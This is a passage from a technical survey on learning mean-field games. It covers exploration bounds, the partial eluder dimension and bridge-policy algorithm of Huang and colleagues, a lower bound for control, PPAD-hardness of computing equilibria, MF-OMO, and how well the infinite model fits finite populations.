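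| Horizon | L_T close to 0 | L_T = 0.1 | L_T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 100 | 254 | 12,800 |
| 20 steps | 400 | 3,280 | 44 million |

With H = 10, L_T = L_r = 0.1, an eluder dimension of 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 200 million rounds, or 2 billion trajectories for control and 4 billion for a game. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they illustrate how the bound scales and don't predict how many trajectories a real learner would use.

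Huang and colleagues conjecture that some exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable under such weak assumptions, but they do not prove a lower bound. They do prove that it disappears if the population update under every fixed policy is a contraction with some factor L_Γ < 1. An error e in the flow then contributes at most e + L_Γe + L_Γ²e + …, or e/(1 − L_Γ), over all later steps. The square of the large bracket becomes

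(1 + L_T / (1 − L_Γ))²

Suppose an infected agent recovers with probability 0.3, and a healthy agent that goes out becomes infected with probability 0.2 times the infected share. Then L_T = 0.2 and L_Γ = 0.9, and the infection dies out by itself. The new factor is 9 for every horizon, while the old one is about 670 for 10 steps and 2 billion for 50. Part of the improvement comes from how the number of steps enters the two bounds, since the old factor is H² even when L_T is close to zero.

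The condition must hold for every policy and every candidate model, so it excludes any infection that can spread from a few cases.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The result does not require contraction or monotonicity, but it does assume realizability, meaning that the true model is one of the candidates. If infection risk is linear in the infected share under every candidate, but the true risk levels off, the guarantee does not apply, however much data the learner collects.

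Transitions and rewards must also be Lipschitz in μ, and the learner must know the starting distribution and the rewards. Huang and colleagues state that their method extends to unknown rewards if the learner has a set of candidate reward functions.

The assumptions about computation are the least realistic. For control, an oracle must find the best combination of a policy and a remaining model. For a game, one oracle computes an equilibrium of the chosen model and another finds the most profitable deviation in any remaining model. With a million candidate models, the statistical bound stays modest because it depends on the logarithm of their number, about 14. But a direct implementation has to compute a separate flow for each candidate and each past policy.

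### Learning without a model

Model-free methods estimate action values or improve a policy directly, without fitting transition probabilities. But in a mean-field problem, the value of an action also depends on how the population will change. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* that the current population state alone does not determine this value. In the two-decision epidemic, the infected share at time 0 is always 0.20, but a healthy agent who goes out at both times incurs a cost of 0.688 if everyone else does the same and 0.56 if the others stay at home at time 0.

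A value-based learner without a model may therefore be unable to predict the flow that the values depend on. Huang and colleagues consider policy-based methods more promising because they only need to estimate values for the policy in use. With function approximation, however, the function class must be able to represent the values of every policy that appears during learning.

Several newer convergence results do not address this exploration problem. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (2025) studies a method that alternates between learning a response to a fixed population and updating the population. One part of its error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the other reflects the limited data used to learn each response. Akbaş and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for Q-learning with a simulator that accepts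 any population state.

Carmona and Laurière give a condition under which random decision rules collect enough data everywhere for online Q-learning over population distributions. The rules must be able to take the population from any grid point to any other, and the probability of choosing one must never fall below a fixed positive level. An epidemic without recovery does not meet this condition because the infected share never goes down.

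### Learning from records

Sometimes the learner cannot run any policies and has only records of past behaviour. Makkar and colleagues study this offline problem for games in which the population matters only through a few numbers, such as the load on each road. The learner must discover these numbers from N recorded episodes. Each episode contains one agent's trajectory and, for every step, a snapshot of K randomly chosen agents.

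As in the 2023 algorithm, the learner keeps all models that fit the data well. But it can score them at the recorded snapshots instead of at their own predicted flows. This adds an error of order 1/√K to the exploitability, which more episodes cannot remove, on top of the ordinary statistical error of order 1/√N.

To choose a policy, the learner evaluates each policy in the least favourable remaining model and every deviation from it in the most favourable one. It then picks the policy with the smallest gap between its own value and that of the best deviation. This gap is an upper bound on the policy's true exploitability as long as the true model remains in the set, so the learner avoids policies for which the records contain little information.

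The guarantee depends on the recorded data being good enough to evaluate some policy close to equilibrium and at least one good response to that policy. The data need not cover every deviation. A coefficient in the bound measures how well accuracy on recorded flows carries over to new ones, and it can be infinite. The bound has no explicit factor of (1 + L_T)^H, but the coefficient includes any compounding of errors in the predicted flow.

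The proof also requires every transition probability to be either zero or above a fixed minimum. Together with continuity, this means that a transition possible in one population is possible in all of them. An infection risk proportional to the infected share violates the condition, because it falls to zero as the infection disappears.

The full algorithm is computationally intractable, so Makkar and colleagues tested only the part that learns to summarise the population. They used a one-step routing game with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each pair. The population distribution has 400 entries, but costs depend on only 56 road loads. A neural network that learned its own summary predicted rewards better, and led to policies closer to equilibrium, than networks of the same size that did not fully use this structure. With enough data, it came close to networks that received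 the true loads. A one-step game has no transitions to learn, so the experiment does not test how errors compound.

### Exploring with less control over agents

Trajectory sampling assumes a controller that can set everyone's policy. *MF-OML* (2024) uses this control to have one randomly chosen agent explore in each run while the other N − 1 follow the current policy. This gives the learner data on untried actions with little effect on a large population. The explorer's role is similar to that of the agent following π̃ in the maximum-likelihood algorithm. Because the explorer cannot take the population to a new state, the learner sees other population states only when the current policy changes.

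An authority that cannot assign policies may still be able to offer payments. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies a mediator who wants the population to reach a desirable state but initially knows neither the transitions nor the agents' own rewards. In each round, the mediator chooses payments that depend on the population distribution, and the agents choose their own policies. The mediator then observes the population distribution and the trajectory of one randomly chosen agent.

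Widmer and colleagues assume only that the agents have low adaptive regret, which means that over any stretch of rounds, no fixed policy would have earned an agent much more than it received. Simple learning rules such as online gradient descent achieve this, so the agents need not compute best responses.

The mediator does not know at first which population distributions are reachable, so it explores optimistically. It aims for the best distribution that some plausible model allows, and pays agents to move towards it. The total shortfall from the best achievable outcome grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The total payment also grows this slowly if the agents have no rewards of their own. If they do, the same bound applies to how much more the mediator pays than a strategy that pays just enough to make the target policy an equilibrium.

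These guarantees cover only transitions that do not depend on the population. For such transitions, the average of two reachable flows is also reachable, and the algorithms use this property. The property fails in the room with two heavy doors. Payments could still bring everyone to the same door, but the proofs do not show how a mediator who must learn the dynamics should choose the payments.

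## Why an equilibrium can take far less data to learn than optimal control

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proved that a social optimum can take exponentially more data to learn than an equilibrium, although the 2023 maximum-likelihood algorithm has similar data bounds for both. An equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by single agents, which leave the population flow unchanged, so the learner can check it using the dynamics along that one flow. A social optimum has to do at least as well as every other policy, with each policy evaluated at the flow it would create.

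### Agreement along one flow

Two models of the two-decision epidemic are identical except for the risk of going out at time 1. In the first, this risk equals the infected share, as it does at time 0 in both models. In the second, it is 36% whatever the share. If all healthy agents go out at time 0, the infected share at time 1 is 36%, so the two models make the same predictions for every agent, including one that keeps its distance. Going out twice is an equilibrium in both models, and data from this one flow are enough to confirm it.

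A planner needs more data. If everyone keeps their distance at time 0, the share stays at 0.20, and the two models give different risks at time 1. In the first model, an initially healthy agent's cost is 0.65 for distancing and then going out, which is less than the 0.688 for going out twice. In the second model, the cost of distancing and then going out is 0.81, so going out twice is the social optimum. To choose between the models, the planner has to run the population at a share that never occurs in equilibrium.

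Huang and colleagues generalise the first half of this example in a lemma on local alignment. They measure how far apart two models M and M' are under a population policy π by

d(M, M' | π) = max over π̃ of E{ Σ_h ‖ P_{M,h}(· | s_h, a_h, μ_{M,h}^π) − P_{M',h}(· | s_h, a_h, μ_{M',h}^π) ‖ }

The norm is the full sum of absolute differences, twice the total variation distance. The expectation follows a lone agent that uses π̃, in whichever of the two models gives the larger value. Each model is evaluated at the flow that it predicts itself. If π has exploitability ε₁ in M, and the two models are at most ε₂ apart under π, then the exploitability of π in M' is at most

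ε₁ + 2(1 + L_r H) ε₂

The proof compares the return of an agent that deviates with the return of an agent that follows π. Both models predict nearly the same transitions for both agents, so each return is nearly the same in both models. The rewards may differ slightly because the models predict slightly different population states, but that difference is at most the sum of the transition differences, which accounts for the term L_r H. The gain from any deviation is therefore nearly the same in the two models.

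The argument uses the dynamics only at the flow induced by π. It fails for control because a planner's alternative policy changes the flow, and two models that match around π may differ completely at the new flow.

### The partial eluder dimension

The full eluder dimension counts how many observations of a state, an action and a population state can each reveal something new. Local alignment allows a smaller count, because the learner can compare models under one population policy at a time. Fix a policy π and a step h, and give each model the population state that it predicts for π:

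P_{M,h}(· | s, a, μ_{M,h}^π)

Only s and a remain as inputs, so each candidate is now an ordinary single-agent model. A pair (s, a) is partially independent of earlier pairs if there are two candidates whose squared differences sum to at most ε² over the earlier pairs but which differ by more than ε at (s, a). The partial eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence, over all choices of π and h, in which every pair is partially independent of those before it.

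With finitely many states and actions, this length is at most |S||A|, because no pair can appear twice. If two models differ by more than ε at a repeated pair, their squared difference at its first appearance already puts the total above the allowed ε². With 10 states and 3 actions, the partial dimension is at most 30.

The full dimension can be exponential in the number of states. Suppose every candidate model gives agents a 50% chance of a good outcome whatever their state and action, except near one special population distribution, where the chance is slightly higher. Each candidate has a different special distribution. An observation near one of them gives no information about the others, so the full dimension is about as large as the number of candidates. If the special distributions lie on a grid with step 1/20 over 10 states, there are about ten million candidates.

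The partial dimension of the same set of models is 1. Once the population policy is fixed, observations at a single state-action pair are enough to determine whether the resulting distribution is special, and other pairs add no further information.

The same gain appears in linear models, but it is smaller. If P(s' | s, a, μ) = φ(s, a) · G(μ)ψ(s'), where φ and G are known and ψ is unknown, the partial dimension is about the number of features in φ, up to a logarithmic factor. G's dependence on the population does not increase it.

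### Testing models under a fixed population policy

The algorithm's only source of data is an elimination routine, which takes a population policy π and repeats four steps:

1. Among the remaining models, find the two models and the deviation π̃ for which the predictions under π differ most.
2. If they differ by no more than a tolerance ε̃, stop.
3. Otherwise collect 2H trajectories while the population follows π, half from agents that also follow π and half from agents that follow π̃.
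4. Discard the models with a low likelihood at their own predicted flows, as in the 2023 algorithm.

When the routine stops, the true model is still among the candidates with high probability, and all the others are within ε̃ of it under π. The routine takes at most about H⁴ × dim / ε̃² repetitions, ignoring logarithmic factors, where dim is the partial eluder dimension. Since the population's policy stays fixed during the routine, any single-agent elimination method with the same guarantee could replace it.

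A badly chosen π may eliminate only one model at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore choose π so that each call either yields an equilibrium or removes at least half of the candidates.

### Scattered models and clustered models

Two models are neighbours under π if they are at most ε₀ apart, where ε₀ is six times the tolerance. The central model for π is the one with the most neighbours, counting itself.

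A small game with eight candidate models shows how the algorithm uses this idea. Agents choose between gates A and B and receive a reward of 1 if they get through. If a share p of the agents chooses A, an agent at B gets through with probability p, so crowding at B lowers its chances. The eight models have the same rule for gate B but different rules for gate A.

In the scattered case, the probability at gate A is q(1 − p), where q takes the values 0.3, 0.4, ..., 1.0. If the population goes to B and one agent tries A, the models predict success rates from 30% to 100%, spaced ten points apart. With a small tolerance, each model's only neighbour is itself. One call of the elimination routine therefore leaves a single model, and the learner returns that model's equilibrium, p = q/(1 + q).

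In general, the algorithm first finds the policy whose central model has the fewest neighbours. If those neighbours make up at most half of the remaining models, it tests that policy. Only neighbours of the true model can survive the test, and the true model has no more neighbours than the central one, so the test eliminates at least half of the remaining models.

In the clustered case, model 0 sets the probability at gate A to 1 − p for every p. Model k, for k from 1 to 7, does the same except when p is within five percentage points of k/8. There it adds a bonus, which is ten points at k/8 and falls to zero at either end of the range. These ranges don't overlap, so at least seven of the eight models agree under every policy. A test at a random policy will probably rule out one model or none.

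The useful policy to test here is p = 0.5. In every model except model 4, both gates let half of the agents through at this policy, so it is an equilibrium. If the test shows a success rate of 50% at gate A, the learner has found an equilibrium and can stop, even though it doesn't know which of the seven remaining models is true. If the test shows 60%, only model 4 remains, and its equilibrium is p = 0.525.

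A planner that observes the 50% average success rate at the equilibrium cannot stop yet, because another split may do better. In model 5, sending 62.5% of the agents to gate A raises the rate to 53.1%. In model 3, sending 37.5% there raises it to 50.6%. The planner therefore has to test both shares.

### The bridge policy

The policy p = 0.5 worked because it was an equilibrium of its own central model. Finding such a policy is harder when the central model changes from one policy to the next. A learner could find the central model for its current policy, move to that model's equilibrium, and repeat. But this loop may cycle, as repeated best responses can, because the central model can change abruptly as the policy changes.

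Huang and colleagues remove the jumps by constructing a policy that they call the bridge policy:

1. Choose a fine grid of policies, and find the central model for each.
2. Build an artificial "bridge model". For a population policy π, it averages the predictions of the central models at the grid policies near π, with weights that fall to zero as the distance from π grows.
3. Compute an equilibrium of the bridge model.

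The bridge model takes the population's policy π as an input in place of the population state. The weights make the model change continuously with π, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium. The learner uses the model only to compute this equilibrium, so it need not match any real mean-field model.

The average is meaningful because central models at nearby policies make similar predictions. In the clustered case, every central model has more than half of the candidates as neighbours, so any two central models share at least one neighbour. For two policies close together, this shared model is near the first central model under one policy and near the second under the other. Its own predictions hardly change between the two policies, so the two central models' predictions must also be similar. The bridge model is therefore close to the central model at every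 policy, and the bridge policy is nearly an equilibrium of its own central model, with exploitability of at most ε/4 under the tolerances in the proof.

The learner now runs the elimination routine with the bridge policy, picks any surviving model, and computes the policy's exploitability in that model. If the result is at most 3ε/4, the algorithm returns the policy, because the surviving models are close enough to the true model that the true exploitability is at most ε.

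If the result is above 3ε/4, the true model cannot be close to the central one, because if it were, local alignment would make the bridge policy nearly an equilibrium of the true model too. The routine therefore eliminates the central model and all its neighbours, which make up more than half of the candidates. Elimination in the scattered case also removes at least half, so the algorithm ends after at most log₂|M| + 1 rounds for |M| candidates, or 4 rounds for eight models and 20 for a million.

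### The number of trajectories

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an ε-Nash equilibrium after a number of trajectories of order

H⁷ (1 + L_r H)² × dim × log³(|M|/δ) / ε²

apart from further logarithms. The elimination routine accounts for H⁵/ε̃², because each of its H⁴/ε̃² repetitions takes 2H trajectories. The other factors of H come from the tolerance ε̃, which has to shrink in proportion to ε / (H(1 + L_r H)) so that small model errors do not add up to a profitable deviation.

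The 2023 bound for games contains the square of ((1 + L_T)^H − 1)/L_T, which grows exponentially with the horizon H. The 2024 bound has a fixed power of H instead. The table compares the two bounds with L_r = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and a dimension of 5 in both, and it omits logarithms and most constants.

| Horizon | L_T | 2023 bound | 2024 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 4 billion | 20 billion |
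| 10 steps | 0.5 | 1.8 trillion | 20 billion |
| 20 steps | 0.1 | 2.1 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 390,000 trillion | 5.8 trillion |

The newer bound is better when the population strongly affects the dynamics, and worse at these horizons when the effect is weak. The missing constants also matter, since the tolerance alone contributes a factor of about 2,300 to the 2024 bound. Neither column predicts how much data a real learner would need.

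The exponential factor disappears because the elimination routine compares models only at their own predicted flows, so the proof does not need to account for how errors at the true flow compound.

A trace of the factor survives in the theorem, which measures the partial dimension at an accuracy proportional to

ε / ( H³ (1 + L_r H)(1 + L_T)^H )

For finite sets this makes no difference, because |S||A| bounds the dimension at every accuracy. For the linear models above, the dimension grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so the factor adds a term of about H log(1 + L_T), which is about 8 when H = 20 steps and L_T = 0.5. In other sets of models the dimension could grow much faster.

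The proof appears to need this extreme accuracy only for a second version of the partial dimension, in which every candidate uses the true flow instead of the flow it predicts. Only this version is guaranteed to be no larger than the full eluder dimension, but using it brings the factor (1 + L_T)^(2H) back into the number of trajectories. The grid of policies for the bridge model also has to be finer by a factor of about (1 + L_T)^H, which adds computation but requires no extra data.

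### How large the set of candidates has to be

Huang and colleagues write that learning a mean-field game is "no more statistically challenging than solving log |M| single-agent RL problems". This justifies their title, which calls the problem "not Statistically Harder" than single-agent learning, only if log |M| is small.

In a finite single-agent problem, a model is a table with |S|²|A| transition probabilities for each step. A set M of candidate models can cover every possible table to a given accuracy with log|M| roughly equal to the number of entries in the table, so log|M| grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

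A mean-field model needs such a table for every population state. If we assume only that the transitions are Lipschitz in μ, log|M| can be as large as the number of grid points needed to cover all distributions, which is exponential in |S|. For example, with 10 states, the 1/20 grid has about ten million points. If a single transition probability can take either of two values at each point, that alone gives log|M| ≈ 6.9 million, and its cube is about 3 × 10²⁰. So the bound is polynomial in |S| only if log|M| is too.

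Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but say that useful sets of models are often far smaller. If a model has a fixed number of parameters, log|M| is that number, up to logarithmic factors. For example, if an epidemic model's infection coefficient and recovery probability are unknown and each is specified to three decimal places, there are about a million candidates, so log|M| is about 14. If transitions depend on μ only through a summary such as its mean, log|M| is again polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

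The reply is convincing for epidemics and traffic, where the infected share or the load on a link contains most of the relevant information. It is weaker for neural networks, which the paper also gives as an example, because with 10,000 weights the cube of log|M| is about 10¹², and the true dynamics must still match one of the candidates. The paper has no lower bound for games, so it does not establish whether the dependence on log|M| is necessary.

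Contraction allows learning without a set of candidates, as in the simulator-based Q-learning of Akbaş and colleagues. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* also bounds the number of trajectories needed to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in games where the equilibrium is unique. Its bound on exploitability has one part for the policy's distance from a best response to the estimated population, and another for the estimate's distance from the population the policy produces. Both results rely on strong structural assumptions to lead the learner to the right population state, while the 2024 algorithm relies on its candidates.

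### Why a planner may have to search every distribution

For control, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential amount of data in the worst case. Their hard problem has three steps, d states and d actions. All agents start in one state, and the first action determines an agent's state at step 2, so the population can reach any distribution μ₂ it likes. Every agent then moves to a good state, which pays 1, with probability

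½ + 2ε × max{ 0, 1 − (L_T / 4ε) ‖μ₂ − μ*‖ }

and otherwise to a bad state, which pays 0. The agent's own state and action at step 2 do not affect the probability. Only the hidden distribution μ* is unknown.

With ε = 0.01 and L_T = 1, the chance of reaching the good state is 52% when the population distribution is μ* and exactly 50% when more than 2% of the agents would have to move to match μ*. A policy within 0.01 of the optimum must therefore bring the population very close to μ*, but testing a distribution outside that 2% range doesn't show which direction to try next.

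The candidates place μ* on a grid coarse enough that the regions of raised probability do not overlap. For ε = 0.01 and L_T = 1, the grid step is 1/20. One further candidate has a probability of 50% everywhere. Each test can fall into at most one region, so K tests check at most K locations. If the true candidate is picked at random, the learner returns a good enough policy with probability at most (K + 1)/|M|.

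With 10 states there are 10,015,006 candidates, and even after five million tests the learner succeeds with probability at most about one half. With 20 states there are about 69 billion candidates. These figures hold even without random noise in the data, because the theorem assumes that each test reveals the exact transition probabilities for every state and action at the chosen policy's flow, which is far more information than trajectory sampling provides.

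For 10 states, log|M| is only about 16, so it does not explain the exponential data requirement. Local alignment explains why finding an equilibrium is easy with the same candidate models. A lone agent cannot change μ₂, and its own choices do not affect its chances, so every policy is an equilibrium in every candidate model and a learner needs no data to find one.

The hard problem is therefore an extreme comparison, because the game is trivial. But the upper bound for games also covers cases where individual choices matter. In the clustered version of the two-gate game, one test was enough to find an equilibrium or eliminate all but one model, while a planner might have to test three different shares.

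The lower bound is a worst case for the planner. A larger hidden gain needs a wider region, because the Lipschitz condition limits how sharply the probability can rise. With 10 states and L_T = 1, raising the gain from 2 to 10 percentage points leaves only 715 hidden locations in the same construction. A planner can also do much better if it knows that the dynamics depend on a few summary numbers.

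A game learner needs less data, but it doesn't get the same result. At an arbitrary equilibrium of the hard problem, agents almost always have a 50% chance of the reward, and the learner never finds that 52% was possible.

### Several types of agents

Many populations contain distinct groups, such as cars and lorries on the same roads. In a multi-type mean-field game, each of W types has its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. The transitions and rewards may depend on the distributions of all types. Agents of the same type are still interchangeable.

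Huang and colleagues reduce this problem to the ordinary one by adding a type label to every state and action. The W groups then form a single population, with each group weighted 1/W, and policies may choose only actions whose label matches that of the agent's state. The same algorithm applies if it searches only among these policies.

The reduction requires the learner to be more accurate, because the return in the combined game is an average over types. If agents of one type could each gain 0.3 by deviating, the average over three types would rise by only 0.1. With W types, an ε-Nash equilibrium of the combined game is therefore only guaranteed to be a Wε-Nash equilibrium of the original. The learner has to reduce its error by a factor of W, which multiplies the number of trajectories it needs by W².

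The dimension also becomes a sum over types, at most Σ|S^w||A^w| for finite sets. With three types of equal size, the bound is thus 27 times as large as with one, apart from logarithms. The bound does not depend directly on the number of agents. This extends the theory to some games between different kinds of agents, but each type must contain many agents. If every agent were its own type, W would equal the number of agents and the mean-field approximation would no longer apply.

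### A heuristic version and its test

The full algorithm searches over all policies and builds a grid of them, which takes exponential computation. Huang and colleagues therefore also propose a heuristic that computes one equilibrium for each candidate model and then considers only these equilibrium policies, both for the population and for a deviating agent.

The heuristic replaces the bridge policy with the equilibrium of the candidate model that has the most neighbours under its own equilibrium. If that model survives the elimination routine, the heuristic returns its equilibrium. This approach is plausible when the candidates are varied enough for their equilibria to reveal the differences between them, but it loses the theoretical guarantee.

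The experiment used randomly generated games with 3 steps, 100 states, 50 actions and 200 candidate models, one of which was true. Transitions depended on the population through known features, and the learner had to identify the unknown part. To compute each equilibrium, the program repeatedly mixed 2% of a best response into the current policy until exploitability fell to 0.0005. There were 25 runs, five on each of five sets of models.

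The heuristic quickly eliminated most models, using far fewer trajectories than the game's 5,000 state-action pairs. The worst exploitability among the remaining models' equilibria fell steadily. These results support the idea that a learner can use a known model structure instead of visiting every state and action. The experiment did not compare the heuristic with another method, and its three-step horizon left little room for errors to compound.

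The candidates may also have been easier to tell apart than intended. Huang and colleagues describe them as small perturbations of one model, but the formula in their appendix gives the shared part a weight of at most 10% and assigns the rest to an independent random matrix. If the code follows that formula, most candidates differed substantially, and a few trajectories would be enough to rule out many.

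## The cost of computing an equilibrium, and its accuracy for finite populations

A learner that has identified the true model still has to compute the model's equilibrium. That equilibrium describes an infinite population, whereas real populations are finite. The data bounds in the last two sections don't account for either problem. Yardim and colleagues showed in 2024 that some mean-field games are as hard to solve as general games between finitely many players, and that some have equilibria that fit even a very large finite population badly.

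### Problems whose solutions always exist

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For many well-known hard problems, such as constructing a school timetable, it is difficult even to tell whether a solution exists. In contrast, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists whenever rewards and transitions are continuous, so the only difficulty is finding it.

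PPAD is a class of search problems of this kind. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, is like a building with 2^n rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit. A short program returns the next room and the previous room for any room number. Room 0 has an exit but no entrance. The route that starts there can't return to a room it has visited, because that room would need another entrance, so the route must end in a room without an exit. The task is to find that room or any other room, except room 0, that has only one door. Following the route always works, but with n = 100 it may pass through 10^30 rooms.

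A problem belongs to PPAD if an efficient procedure translates it into End-of-the-Line. It is PPAD-complete if End-of-the-Line also translates efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium between two players who each choose from a finite list of strategies is PPAD-complete.

Even when a problem is proven to be PPAD-complete, its intractability is still a conjecture, and Yardim and colleagues presented it as one in 2024. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, every PPAD problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. If the conjecture is false, all PPAD-complete problems are tractable.

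### Two players inside one population

Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for games that look simple, with two steps, transitions that do not depend on the population, and rewards linear in μ.

The proof hides a two-player game inside a mean-field game. Suppose player 1 receives A(i, j) and player 2 receives B(i, j) when they choose strategies i and j. Half of the population starts in a state that stands for player 1, and the other half in a state that stands for player 2. At the first step, each agent picks one of its player's strategies and moves to the state for that strategy. At the second step, an agent at strategy i of player 1 receives

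½ + ½ Σ_j μ(j) A(i, j)

where μ(j) is the share of the population at strategy j of player 2. Agents in the other half receive the same expression with B in place of A.

The mixture of strategies in each half now acts as one player's randomised strategy. If no agent can gain by switching strategies, neither player can. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same side, and player 2 wins otherwise. The mean-field version has six states, and in equilibrium each half of the population splits evenly between heads and tails. When both players have the same number of strategies and the mean-field policy has exploitability ε, neither player can gain more than 8ε by switching.

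This theorem treats ε as part of the input, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially in 1/ε. Such an algorithm could still be practical at moderate accuracy.

A second reduction fixes ε in advance and requires exploitability of at most ε/|S|, but it needs more complicated rewards, built from arithmetic, maxima and minima. It starts from a circuit whose gates have values between 0 and 1 and either add their inputs, compare them or output a constant. Each of the V gates is assigned 1/V of the population, and the fraction of those agents that choose action 1 represents the gate's value. Action 1 earns more when this fraction is below the gate's correct output, and action 0 earns more when it is above. In equilibrium, every gate therefore has approximately the correct value.

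The problem is hard because the circuit may contain loops. If gate u copies gate v, and v equals 1 − u, both must be ½, but no order of evaluation produces this answer. With thousands of connected loops, finding consistent values is PPAD-complete. The rewards also depend on V times the population shares, so they become steeper as the circuit grows. Each game has finite Lipschitz constants, but no single bound holds for all the games.

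### Stationary populations are hard even without choices

In a finite-horizon game, the population flow under a given policy is easy to compute one step at a time. In the stationary formulation, even this computation can be hard. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding a population distribution that approximately reproduces itself under a fixed policy is PPAD-complete when the transitions are Lipschitz functions built from the same operations as the rewards above.

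The construction has one state for each gate of a circuit and one base state. From the base state, an agent moves to a gate's state with a probability that depends on the shares of agents at the gate's inputs, then returns at the next step. The share of agents at each gate represents the gate's value. There is only one action, so every policy is optimal and any stable population gives an equilibrium. Finding stationary equilibria is therefore at least as hard as solving the circuit.

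These results concern games with many states. With two states, such as healthy and infected, finding a stable population means solving one equation with one unknown, which bisection does quickly.

Magnino and colleagues avoid the general problem in their benchmark by assuming that every policy has exactly one stationary population. Their epidemic model violates this assumption. With its infection coefficient of 0.5 and recovery probability of 0.1, infected shares of 0% and 80% are both stationary if all healthy agents socialise fully.

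### What this means for learning algorithms

The exploration algorithms of Huang and colleagues rely on solvers for problems of this kind, so a polynomial bound on the number of trajectories does not guarantee that they run in polynomial time. Yardim and colleagues describe the 2023 algorithm as computationally intractable in general.

Monotonicity removes the difficulty in the two-player construction when the game is zero-sum. In that case B = −A, so the two halves' terms in the Lasry-Lions sum cancel, and the mean-field game satisfies the weak form of the monotonicity inequality. Linear programming solves zero-sum games in polynomial time, so the hard cases must come from games in which the players' interests are partly aligned. Contraction also makes equilibria easy to compute, but finite games rarely have this property without smoothing.

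Typical games may be easy to solve even though the worst case is hard. In random games with 25 states, 10 actions, multiplicative transitions and additive rewards, Magnino and colleagues found that the damped best-response loop reached an average exploitability of about 0.00003. They recommend trying the plain loop first, since a more elaborate method is unnecessary if the loop settles within a few rounds. However, no such test can show that a solver works for every model a learner might consider, especially when the models come from a flexible class such as neural networks.

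### Equilibrium search as a minimisation problem

To avoid assuming contractivity or monotonicity, *MF-OMO* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2022) recasts the search for an equilibrium as minimising a single function F that is zero exactly at equilibria.

The minimisation adjusts three sets of numbers together. The first is a guess at the state-action flow ν. The second is a value v_h(s) for every state and step, and the third is a slack z_h(s, a) ≥ 0, which measures how much worse action a is than the best action. F adds up three residuals:

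1. **Flow residual.** For every state and step, the squared difference between the share of agents in ν and the share that the flow equation predicts from the previous step.
2. **Bellman residual.** For every state, action and step, the square of v_h(s) − r_h(s, a, ν_h) − Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a, ν_h) v_{h+1}(s') − z_h(s, a).
3. **Complementarity residual.** The sum of z_h(s, a) ν_h(s, a), which is zero only if agents never use an action with positive slack.

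If the first two residuals are zero, ν is a possible population flow and v is an upper bound on what an agent can earn from each state. Guo and Laurière derive the connection to the third from linear-programming duality. For a fixed flow, the average of v over the starting distribution, minus the return of the current policy, equals the complementarity residual. The third residual is therefore at least as large as the exploitability. When it is also zero, no agent can gain by deviating, and the policy

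π_h(a | s) = ν_h(s, a) / Σ_{a'} ν_h(s, a')

is a Nash equilibrium.

Earlier methods alternate between solving for a policy over the whole horizon and recomputing the whole flow. Each term of F involves at most two neighbouring steps, so a program can evaluate different parts of a long horizon in parallel.

### Local minima and multiple equilibria

F is not convex because it contains products of its variables. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the variables in the direction that reduces F fastest, can therefore stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

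Suppose agents choose once between places A and B. The reward at B is always 0, and the reward at A is 0.1 + (1 − 2q)², where q is the share of agents at B. A is always better, so in the only equilibrium everyone chooses A. But A's advantage is smallest at q = ½, where it is 0.1. With the best possible v and z, F is 0.005 at that point, and any small change in q increases it. Gradient descent stops if it reaches this point, even though an agent could gain 0.05 by always choosing A. The failure is at least easy to detect, because F is positive.

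*MF-OMO* proves that if the rewards and transitions are smooth and satisfy a mild technical condition, projected gradient descent converges to an equilibrium from any starting flow close enough to one. If no other equilibrium lies nearby, it converges to that one. When there are finitely many equilibria, the method can therefore find all of them from suitable starting points. The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate or a way to tell in advance how close the starting flow must be.

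In the game with two meeting places, the equilibrium that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting point. Each person's reward is the share of people at the same place, and F is zero at all three equilibria. If v and z always take their best values, gradient descent with small steps leads to the even split when between 20% and 80% of people start at the first place. From any other starting share, it leads to the nearer of the two equilibria where everyone is at the same place. The best-response loop instead moves away from the even split.

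When transitions do not depend on the population and rewards are linear in it, *MF-OMO* reduces finding an equilibrium to solving a finite number of linear programs. At an equilibrium, each state-action pair has either no agents or no slack at each step. Fixing which of the two holds for each pair and step makes the remaining conditions linear. But 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps give 600 such choices, and so about 4 × 10^180 possible combinations. This class includes the two-step games that Yardim and colleagues proved PPAD-complete, so a finite method may still be slow.

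Even a nearly zero F may not guarantee low exploitability. If F is at most ε², the exploitability is at most Cε + ε², where C grows exponentially with the horizon when transitions depend on μ and polynomially when they do not. For 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps, rewards of at most 1 and L_T = 0.5, the bound guarantees exploitability of at most 0.01 only once F is below about 4 × 10^−18. Even if transitions do not depend on μ, F must be below about 10^−16. A planner that knows the model can instead compute a policy's exploitability directly, with one forward pass for the flow and two backward passes for the values.

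### How closely N agents follow the infinite model

Suppose the planner has an exact mean-field equilibrium and gives the equilibrium policy to N agents. Their distribution varies randomly around the predicted flow, and an agent may gain by deviating in the finite game.

Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the population update can increase the distance between two populations under the same policy. L is at most 1 + L_T. With rewards between 0 and 1, Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability among N agents is at most of order

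H² (1 − L^H) / ( (1 − L) √N )

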